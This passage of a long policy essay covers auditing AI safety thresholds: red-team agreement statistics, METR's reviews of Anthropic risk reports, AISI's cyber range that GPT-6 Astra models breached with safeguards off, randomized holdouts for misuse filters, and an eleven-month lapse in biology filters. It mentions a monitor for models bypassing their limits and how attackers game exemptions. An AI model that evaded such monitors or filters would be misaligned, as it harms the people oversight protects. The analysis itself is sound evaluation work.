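The auditor has to decide in advance what happens if the teams disagree. If each team recognizes a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time, and the teams make their mistakes independently, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

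| Rule for declaring a crossing | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either team is enough | 91% | 19% |
| Both teams must agree | 49% | 1% |

When a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, the first rule is usually better. A developer that chose between the rules after seeing a split result could get whichever verdict it wanted.

The auditor also needs a measure of disagreement. Take two red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and have them rate the same 20 snapshots as above or below a threshold. Both rate four as above and eleven as below. Team A alone rates another four as above, and Team B alone rates one. They agree on 15 of 20, or 75%, but some of this agreement could be luck. Team A rates 40% of the snapshots as above and Team B 25%, so if they assigned ratings at random in these proportions, they would agree 0.40 × 0.25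 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.75 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when crossings are rare. If two teams each flagged 5% of models at random, they would still agree on about 90% of them.

In this example, four of the five disagreements go in the same direction, which suggests a difference in method. The logs show that Team A used 100 million tokens per attempt and Team B only 10 million, so Team B repeats its work with the larger budget. The result depends on which snapshots it repeats:

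| | Both above | Only A above | Only B above | Both below | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 75% | 0.44 |
| B repeats the four that only A rated above | 7 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 90% | 0.79 |
| B repeats all 15 it had rated below | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 85% | 0.69 |

Repeating only the disputed cases exaggerates the agreement, because Team B's results can then move toward Team A's but never away from them. Repeating all 15 is fairer, and it identifies one more snapshot that Team A may have missed. Under a rule that requires both teams to find a crossing, the change in budget alone raises the number of crossings from four to seven. With only 20 snapshots, the 95% interval around the first kappa runs from about 0 to 0.9, so the auditor should publish the counts as well as kappa.

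### METR's review of the February 2026 report

Outside reviews of real threshold decisions have been less formal than this. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its rewritten policy. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's staff sorted the problems they found by severity, reserving "critical" for any that would probably change the conclusion. They called several problems significant and none critical.

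The worst problem was in the survey's central question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

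The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and the table containing the central question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It had counted one of the five as a no even though that person never answered the question directly. Nobody asked the other eleven whether they had been too optimistic, which is the same mistake as repeating only the disputed snapshots. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

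Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research also left a gap, because AI could speed up progress dramatically well before that point, for example by running and analyzing every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Even a flawless survey about full automation would not have detected such a speedup.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of METR's own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The tests are a replication with new material. The lack of reports is also better evidence here than it is for weapons, since Anthropic listed only monitoring and assessment as measures against this risk and had no filters to stop customers from automating their research. But the months of public use came after Anthropic had made its decision.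 An auditor should record separately that the company's verdict was probably correct and that its evidence was inadequate.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a full draft in April. It then published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the company's planned corrections, including one about the miscounted answer. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism.

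### The November assessment

METR next examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the subject of the company's rewritten threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 11-week investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

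The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, originally developed by the research group Epoch AI. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The threshold is 2, so it's unclear from these figures alone whether Anthropic had crossed it. The evaluators also guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

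Outsiders without access to unreleased models could not have repeated this work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in speed. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

Access also let the evaluators compare what Anthropic had said publicly in August with what it had written privately. In the public version of its risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, which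 it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration. METR's evaluators had derived the estimate of 1.97 mentioned earlier from Anthropic's own figures, and they thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters a great deal when the estimate is within 2% of the threshold.

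Readers can check little of this themselves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could disclose that redactions existed and whether their findings depended on them, and they listed the important evidence they could not discuss. They acknowledged that readers had to rely on their judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

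Anthropic's concern that the details could help competitors speed up is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could bring about the danger the threshold is meant to warn of. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could still repeat the analysis from the unredacted files without publishing them.

The assessment was mainly a new analysis of Anthropic's records. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so any error in the company's benchmark scores would have carried over into the estimate. Preserved weights would help correct those scores, but they can't show how fast a company was progressing, which also depends on its staff and computing power. Someone auditing this threshold later would need dated records of all of these. They would also need the date each model became available to most employees, so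 that they could place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

### The December 2026 cyber range

AISI's test of OpenAI's Astra models relied much less on the developer's own evidence. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's most secure simulated company network, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier simulated networks, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find, and its security controls are stronger.

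Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
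|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The missing run hardly affects the result. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and a failed twelfth run would have lowered that limit only to 62%.

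AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability and not what a member of the public could do with them. The attack was also easier than a real one because there were no active defenders and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had this extra access too, its failures suggest that the access was not enough by itself for the attack to succeed.

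AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on September 1, and the results replicate the ability behind that rating on a test OpenAI did not design. Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but by a smaller margin. The average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra in Irregular's simulated attack scenarios, compared with a rise from zero to 100% on Zero Energy.

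The choice of range matters just as much for a model that fails. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes AISI's older 32-step attack, so someone with only that range would have placed Sol near the top of the scale, while someone with only Zero Energy would have placed it at the bottom. Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, though time and cost still do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

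Repeating all 23 successful runs would take less than $7,000 in model usage at the median costs. The main obstacles to a replication are the months of design work and the need for permission from OpenAI, the only company that could supply the Astra models with their safeguards off.

None of this measures real-world harm, which also depends on how many people attack and how much damage each success does. Cyber ranges are also limited as a measure of the chance of success. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. An attacker who has to stay hidden from a security team for 15 hours has a harder task than Astra had. Running Zero Energy another hundred times would make AISI more certain of the success rate on that range, but no more certain of the success rate against a defended company.

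### Who the reviewers depend on

Outside reviewers depend on developers for access. For its May review, METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't veto or redact the review, although it was critical. METR was also free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Without that freedom, the public record could contain only the reviews that a developer liked.

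The terms have since improved, though unevenly. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could still veto the reviewers' work, which was based solely on the company's internal report. For the assessment published in November, Anthropic had the right to redact but provided far more data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR staff worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

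Anthropic supplied METR with free tokens for the November work. METR's website lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens. An evaluator that will need these companies' cooperation again has a reason to be gentle with them, even if nobody asks it to be. METR seems to have resisted this so far, since it criticized Anthropic's evidence in both of its 2026 reviews of automated research. A developer could remove much of the incentive by promising several years of access in advance, whatever the reviewers conclude.

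Reviewers may also share the developer's methods, which is harder to detect because it requires no pressure or bad faith. METR's main public estimate in November came from Anthropic's own index. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as an outside opinion.

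In the earlier calculation, two independent teams caught 91% of dangerous models when an alarm from either team was enough. If both teams use the same tools and so make the same mistakes, they catch 70%, no more than one team would alone. An auditor who can commission only one replication should therefore choose a team with its own tests over one that would rerun the developer's tests, unless there is a specific reason to think the developer ran them badly.

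## Withholding or delaying the response in some cases

Capability tests measure only what a model can do, even when many teams repeat them. A developer can measure how many people would misuse the model and how many of them the safeguards stop by leaving the safeguards off, or delaying them, in a few randomly chosen cases. Researchers who study bail and companies that block fraudulent payments have already developed many of the methods.

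### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

A court can find out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general difficulty. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when the decision under study determines which cases get one. Released defendants are a poor guide to jailed ones, even when their files look alike, because judges also react to things nobody records.

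Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with a prediction algorithm using a method they called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 while a strict one releases 80. The researcher removes the ten people the algorithm rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, as if they had been jailed too. This leaves 80 people whose outcomes are all on record, to compare with the strict judge's 80. The method can show what would happen if the algorithm jailed more people than the lenient judge did, but not if it jailed fewer.

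Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same problem while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether an algorithm was right to reject applicants whom the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants whom it would have approved and the officers had turned down. The analyst could only work out the best and worst cases, by assuming first that all of those applicants would have repaid and then that none would.

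A filter on an AI model creates the same gap. If it blocks 10,000 requests a month and a looser version would have allowed 3,000 of them, the number of those 3,000 that would have led to harm could be anything from zero to all of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an exact answer only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision was unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of getting through. Both assumptions are hard to believe of a judge or a filter, but a developer can make them true by exempting cases at random.

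### How Stripe measures the fraud it blocks

In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe did this. Stripe's software scores each payment for fraud risk and blocks those above a cutoff. Like the hospital software that flags patients, such a model distorts the data for its successor. In Manapat's example, a second model trained the same way a year later looks much worse, mainly because the first had kept much of the fraud out of the new data.

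The simplest remedy is to let a random 5% of the flagged payments through. In Manapat's made-up example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the cutoff. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 of them are fraudulent, which suggests that about 80% of all flagged payments, or 80,000, are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the cutoff, so the model flags about 80,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

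Stripe refined this by making exemptions rarer as the score rises. A payment just above the cutoff is a close call, so its outcome is informative. A payment with the maximum score is almost certainly fraud, and letting it through mostly wastes money. Manapat suggests budgeting for the experiment, for example by deliberately accepting $10,000 of fraud a month. For every payment, the company logs the score, the chance of exemption and the action it took. It can then use the same data to estimate how many other cutoffs would have performed.

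Manapat also reports two difficulties. Stripe's first running estimates, each based on the previous 90 days, fluctuated because a payment with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exemption stood for 10,000 similar ones, so a single such payment could shift the estimate. The second difficulty was that fraudsters often retry a card that fails. These attempts are not independent, so the company should let through or block the whole session, not each payment separately.

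Stripe gets its labels from cardholders, who dispute strange charges they notice, usually within about two months. AI developers mostly lack this advantage, because somebody who misuses a chatbot may leave no trace that leads back to it. An AI developer should therefore measure harms that show up quickly and that it can link to an account, such as spam, and should decide beforehand what counts as harmful. If reviewers only read the exempted conversations, they will learn what people asked for but not what they did afterwards.

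### Ten harmful cases out of 500

Suppose that an AI developer's filter flags 10,000 low-severity cases in a month, each from a different account. The developer forms a holdout by randomly exempting 500 of them, and 10 of these prove harmful. Each case had a 5% chance of exemption, so each exempted case stands for 1/0.05, or 20, flagged ones. The estimated number of harmful cases among all 10,000 is

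10 × (1 / 0.05) = 200.

When the chance of exemption differs between cases, the analyst divides one by each harmful case's chance of exemption and adds up the results. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

With only ten harmful cases, chance could easily have made the count six or fifteen. The 95% range for the true share of harmful cases is about 1% to 3.65%, or roughly 100 to 365 out of 10,000. Exempting 2,000 cases would narrow the range to about 145 to 270, but it would let around 40 harmful cases through instead of 10.

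The estimate also lets a developer apply the cost rule. If 200 flagged cases are harmful, the filter blocks 49 harmless requests for every harmful one. Even if it prevented every harm, it would be worth having only if one harm is worse than 49 mistaken refusals. Across the estimate's range, that figure runs from about 26 to 100. A developer that considers one case of spam as bad as 200 mistaken refusals can keep the filter without waiting for better data, and one that considers it only as bad as 10 should drop it.

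So far the example has assumed that blocking a request prevents the harm. That holds for loans, since nobody can default on a loan they never got, but a blocked user can reword the request or go to another company's model. The developer should therefore follow the blocked accounts too. Suppose 48 of the 9,500 blocked accounts cause the same kind of harm anyway. That is about 0.5%, compared with 2% of the exempted accounts, so the filter prevents about three-quarters of the harm, or 150 cases out of 200, with a 95% range of about 60 to 310 cases prevented. A holdout like this lets the developer measure the risk without safeguards separately from the share of it that safeguards remove, which isn't possible when everyone is protected.

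A holdout with no harmful cases needs to be interpreted as carefully as a year with no incidents. If none of the 500 exempted cases had proved harmful, up to 60 of the 10,000 cases could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence.

An attacker can also exploit the holdout. Someone who opens 20 accounts has a 64% chance that the developer has exempted at least one of them. Someone who can send a request 20 times has the same chance if the developer makes a new random draw for each request. The developer should instead draw once for each verified person or organization and keep the result secret. This also reduces what D'Amour calls interference, where the decision in one case affects the outcome in another. For example, an exempted user might pass the model's answers to a blocked one.

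### Staggered, silent and withdrawal designs

In a staggered roll-out, everyone eventually gets the safeguard, but a lottery determines when. Suppose two equal groups of accounts each cause 40 incidents in January, when neither has the safeguard. In February, the first group gets it and causes 30 incidents, while the second causes 60 without it. Comparing the two groups in February shows a 50% reduction. Comparing the first group only with its own January count would show a 25% reduction, because misuse was rising at the time. The comparison ends in March, when the second group gets the safeguard too, so this design suits harms that appear within days. If someone got help in February and acted on it in August, auditors could easily miss the incident or count it in the wrong month.

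An experiment can also test how the length of the delay affects outcomes. Suppose a developer suspends 1,000 suspicious accounts immediately and another 1,000 after a week, and the owners of the first group cause 5 further incidents while the owners of the second cause 75. Each day of delay then adds about ten incidents per 1,000 accounts. An auditor could use this figure to judge whether a response was fast enough.

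A developer can run a filter silently, recording what it would have blocked but letting everything through. By tracking the outcomes, the developer can calculate how many of the flagged cases led to harm. This requires no lottery and gives a more precise estimate than a holdout, but it allows much more harm. In the earlier example, a silent run would have let all 200 harmful cases happen instead of 10. The developer also can't learn from a silent run how many of those cases the filter would have prevented, since nobody encountered it.

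Silent running is much safer if an older filter stays on while the new one is tested. As with the loan company, the developer can then see the outcomes of the extra requests that a stricter new filter would have blocked, but not of those that a looser one would have allowed, because the old filter has already stopped them. D'Amour describes a partial solution. A trial that randomly assigns cases to two different human procedures can reduce the uncertainty about a third rule that nobody has yet put into effect.

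The last design starts with the safeguard on for everyone and later withdraws it for random groups. Medical researchers use the same approach to test whether patients still need a drug. This design shows whether a safeguard is still useful, perhaps years after the trigger, and the developer can restore protection quickly because it is already built. But people the safeguard discouraged may have left, and the developer may have banned others. If half of the would-be abusers are gone and don't return during the test, a withdrawal would find about 100 harmful cases in 10,000, whereas a holdout from the first day would have found 200. An auditor who took the lower figure as the original risk might wrongly conclude that the trigger was a false alarm.

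### What developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published an experiment that randomly withholds a safeguard. The closest published work measures how often filters interfere with legitimate use, which is easier to measure than the harm they prevent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test in which a new version of Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests flagged exchanges without blocking them. In this "shadow deployment on production traffic", the new version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% reported for the previous version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the figure more carefully, because the filter refused nothing and some of the flagged exchanges may not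 have been harmless. Neither the 0.05% nor the 0.38% measures how many people would have gone on to do harm.

For the first version of the filter, Anthropic compared refusals on its consumer traffic with and without it and found no statistically significant increase. It also compared jailbreak attempts with and without the filter, which cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. This second comparison used test attacks, so it did not measure the behavior of real users.

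To test a system that monitors long-running sessions for signs that a model is bypassing its limits, OpenAI instead replayed a small set of internal deployments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the monitor on. This tests whether the monitor catches known problems. Because OpenAI chose the cases for their bad outcomes, the replay can't show how common such outcomes are or how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. The long gap in weapons filtering described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* was unplanned, and the unfiltered users were not chosen at random.

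### What a developer could vary

A developer decides only once for each model whether it has crossed a threshold, so there is no large set of triggers from which to draw a random sample. Experiments on users can test the safeguards that follow a trigger, and not all of those:

| Safeguard | What the developer could randomize | What it should leave fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter strictness | How many probably harmless requests the filter blocks as a precaution | Blocking of clearly dangerous requests |
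| Account reviews | How soon a review takes place, or whether a warning precedes suspension | Immediate action on signs of severe harm |
| Access tiers | When qualified applicants get wider access | Identity checks and monitoring |
| Delayed release | The order in which customers get the model | The rule that safeguards must be ready first |
| Security of the weights | Nothing | All of it, since a thief needs only one copy |

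Filter strictness is probably the best candidate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters to block some requests it knew were likely benign. It called these the safety margin, and made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The margin covers some benign requests and many low-risk dual use ones, such as looking for software flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic could give random groups of customers a larger or smaller margin and count how many dangerous requests get past the filter in each group. If the larger margin stopped no more of them, it would inconvenience customers without improving safety. Help with ransomware and other prohibited uses should stay blocked for everyone.

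A developer that has already decided to loosen a filter can run this kind of experiment at no extra risk. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter so that it would trigger on far fewer benign requests. A company making such a change could first make it for a random half of its customers and compare the two halves for a month. Fewer people would have the looser filter that month than if everyone got it at once.

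OpenAI responds to suspicious use in steps that a developer could also vary. It may hold back an answer while it runs further checks. An organization whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. For mild abuse, randomly giving organizations three or seven days would show how much misuse the extra days allow. But OpenAI currently applies these measures to suspicious biological and chemical activity, where a longer grace period would be a poor thing to test. A trial that randomly blocked borderline users could also do lasting damage to innocent ones, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual user's identifier.

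A lottery could decide which organizations get expanded access first. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals three levels of access with reduced blocking. If 400 organizations qualified for the lowest level, Anthropic could admit 200 at random immediately and the rest a month later, then compare how many flaws each group fixed and how often monitoring found signs of misuse. The waiting group would keep the ordinary filters. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a grant, and it normally requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. An experiment should exclude customers who are exempt from data retention, because nobody could monitor their use. It should also exclude the highest tier, where Anthropic and the US government examine each organization in depth together.

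### When it is acceptable to withhold a safeguard

A developer can defend withholding a safeguard at random when the possible harm is small and reversible and the developer is monitoring closely enough to stop the trial in time. The spam example meets these conditions. The developer can delete the messages, close the accounts and end the trial early after, say, 20 harmful cases. It should also compensate outsiders for any damage, because users can agree to the experiment through the terms of service but the people who receive the spam have not agreed to it.

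Mass-casualty risks fail all these tests, and no holdout would be both safe and large enough for the developer to learn much about them. Suppose that each exempted request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs $10 billion. Exempting 500 requests adds an expected loss of $5 million, yet there is a 99.95% chance that nothing happens, which is also what the developer would see if the requests were harmless. To have a 95% chance of observing at least one catastrophe, the developer would have to exempt about three million requests, which would cause three catastrophes on average.

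A developer that refuses to experiment may keep a useless safeguard for years, hindering legitimate researchers. That is some reason to experiment at the outer edge of a biology filter, where the blocked requests are very likely benign, but not to let through requests that experts recognize as work on a weapon. The developer can also compare two safeguards that it has reason to think are equally strong, so that nobody goes unprotected.

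Experiments work best when attackers don't know who is exempt, but secrecy has drawbacks. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) discusses a safeguard that Anthropic built into Fable 5 to make it less effective at developing competing frontier language models. According to the post, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not plan to tell users when it did. After protests from AI researchers, the company made the safeguard visible within days. The post concedes that attackers find it harder to get around a safeguard they can't see, but objects that users can't report mistakes they don't know about. A developer can avoid most of this problem by announcing the experiment's purpose, size and dates, telling users whenever a filter blocks them, and keeping only the list of exempted accounts secret.

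### Can mild harms stand in for severe ones?

If holdouts are acceptable only for mild harms, a developer might argue that the results carry over to severe ones. It could claim, for example, that a filter that prevents three-quarters of spam probably also prevents about three-quarters of weapons projects.

Inverse-probability weighting does not support this step. A case with a 5% chance of exemption counts 20 times, but a case with no chance of exemption would count 1/0 times, which is undefined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises the same problem for bail, since some defendants are not eligible for it, and proposes using expert knowledge to fill part of the gap. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), if several decision-makers consistently reject a type of case, the analyst using this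 method assumes that the outcome would have been bad. For AI, experts could agree that a request is dangerous, but this would not tell the auditor whether the sender had the will and the means to carry out an attack.

A filter might also stop a smaller share of attackers than of spammers, because many spammers will move to an easier target, while someone who has planned an attack for a year may spend weeks looking for a way around the filter. The share could instead be larger if a weapons project needs many answers in a row, since each one is another chance to catch it. Developers also often use separate filters for different subjects, in which case a trial of the spam filter doesn't test the weapons filter.

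Some findings are more likely to carry over. If the same staff review both kinds of account, a trial on mild cases can measure how long reviews take and how often two reviewers disagree. It can also measure how many banned users come back under another name, though determined attackers would probably return more often.

A developer that wants to use a filter's effect on mild harms to estimate its effect on severe ones can partly test that inference. It could run holdouts at three levels of severity, all low enough to be ethically acceptable. If the filter prevented 80% of the mildest harms, 65% of the next level and 45% of the most serious, the developer should not assume that it would prevent 80% of harms from weapons. A steady 75% at all three levels would be more encouraging, although the jump in severity to a mass-casualty attack would still be far larger than any the developer had tested.

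Test attacks can also link results on minor misuse to severe misuse, because a developer can run them at every level of severity without letting real users do harm. Anthropic's figures for its first filter amount to a 95% reduction in successful jailbreaks. Suppose a similar test on spam also gave 95%, but a holdout showed that the filter prevented only 75% of the spam. The test would have overstated the filter's effect, perhaps because blocked spammers went to other models, and an auditor would have good reason to doubt the 95% for weapons too. If the test and the holdout agreed on spam, the weapons figure would deserve somewhat more trust, but it would still depend on testers behaving like real attackers.

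## Learning from gaps in safeguards and from other developers' releases

No developer should withhold its weapons safeguards from real users as an experiment, but Anthropic accidentally left real users without them for almost a year. Developers also release similar models at different times and with different protections. An auditor can treat the lapse and these differences as natural experiments, though the groups of users being compared may differ in ways that a planned holdout would have evened out.

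### Eleven months without a biology filter

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 filters in May 2025, it overlooked the conversations that people hired by outside vendors have with its models to give feedback on the answers. The filters against biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its 186-page August 2026 risk report, in Section 4.5.8.2.2 according to Mowshowitz.

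According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors, and it acknowledges that many of them could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers its policy covers. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that the filters would have caught.

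To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the gap for harmful biological content. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, adds that the search covered the transcripts Anthropic had retained. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 of them as high risk, and staff then read some of these:

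| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have helped with either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

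### What the clean search shows

If a share *q* of contractors were attackers and the search would have found any attacker among the 50,000, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 3/50,000, so at 95% confidence *q* was at most 6 in 100,000. If the search would have caught only half of all attackers, the limit doubles to 12 in 100,000.

Attackers are probably much rarer than that, and then a clean search is what one would expect whether or not the filters matter:

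| Share of people who are attackers | Expected number among 50,000 | Chance of finding none with a perfect search | Chance if the search catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 78% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 1 in 5 million | 0.01 | 99% | 99.5% |

In the earlier example of a model that multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 2.5, the trigger was justified if 20 people a year tried to cause a catastrophe and looked like a false alarm if only two did. If the model had 100 million users, 20 attackers would be one user in five million. A group of 50,000 users would include no attackers 99% of the time if there were 20 in total, and 99.9% of the time if there were two, so the clean search hardly helps an auditor choose between the two verdicts. The gap would have had to cover three million people to rule out a rate of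 one in a million.

The auditor should count people rather than exchanges, because one person's exchanges are not independent. A contractor with no interest in weapons is equally harmless in every conversation. Counting exchanges makes the result look much stronger, since zero cases in 133 million gives an upper limit of about 2 in 100 million.

Anthropic could use the red-teaming exercises to estimate how much its search catches, because it knows which contractors had instructions to seek dangerous answers. If those contractors held 500 conversations and Sonnet 5 flagged 378, the search catches about three-quarters of such conversations. Real attackers might phrase their questions more carefully, so the share caught could be lower for them.

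A search can also miss whole sets of transcripts. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached real systems on the internet, and found three. In August it discovered that the review had skipped a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found the same four cases. An auditor of the contractor gap should therefore ask for a list of every system that stored conversations and ask which of them the search covered.

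The red-teaming transcripts deserve more attention than they got. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Someone in that job could have asked about weapons repeatedly without arousing suspicion. If the 30 transcripts that staff read were a random sample of the 378, finding no misuse in them is compatible with as many as 34 cases in the whole set. Reading the other 348 would help, but a real attacker's questions might look just like the assigned ones, so the auditor should also compare each person's questions with their assignment.

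Anthropic's reassurance about short conversations depends on how attackers would use a model. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use probably adds more risk, but objects that an attacker may be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve.

Even if Anthropic is right about this, its search was poorly suited to finding such a project. The company is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because the requests in a weapons project may each look harmless, and their purpose may be clear only when they are read together. A search that rates one transcript at a time could easily miss such a project. Anthropic could instead group the transcripts by person and have staff read the full history of, say, the 200 people who asked most about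 relevant areas of biology.
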